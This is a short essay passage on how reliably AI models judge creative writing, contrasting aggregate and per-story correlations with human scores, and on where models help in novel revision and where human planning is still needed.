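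The evidence on how well models judge writing is mixed. Feng and colleagues' automatic method ranked models almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.93. But that correlation is based on averages over 221 tasks, where errors on individual texts tend to cancel out, and a novelist has to choose between individual drafts. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, the correlation between automatic and human scores for single stories was 0.55 overall and only 0.38 for style and creativity.

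Models are therefore likely to be most useful in revision for correcting faults that anyone can check, such as an eye colour that changes between chapters. Elkins's second difficulty requires a different kind of revision, such as noticing that a minor guest in chapter 2 could matter in chapter 20 and rewriting both chapters. A model can write the new versions, but it first has to identify the change as worth making. In the most successful method Elkins's laboratory has found so far, a person helps with planning, evaluating and revising.
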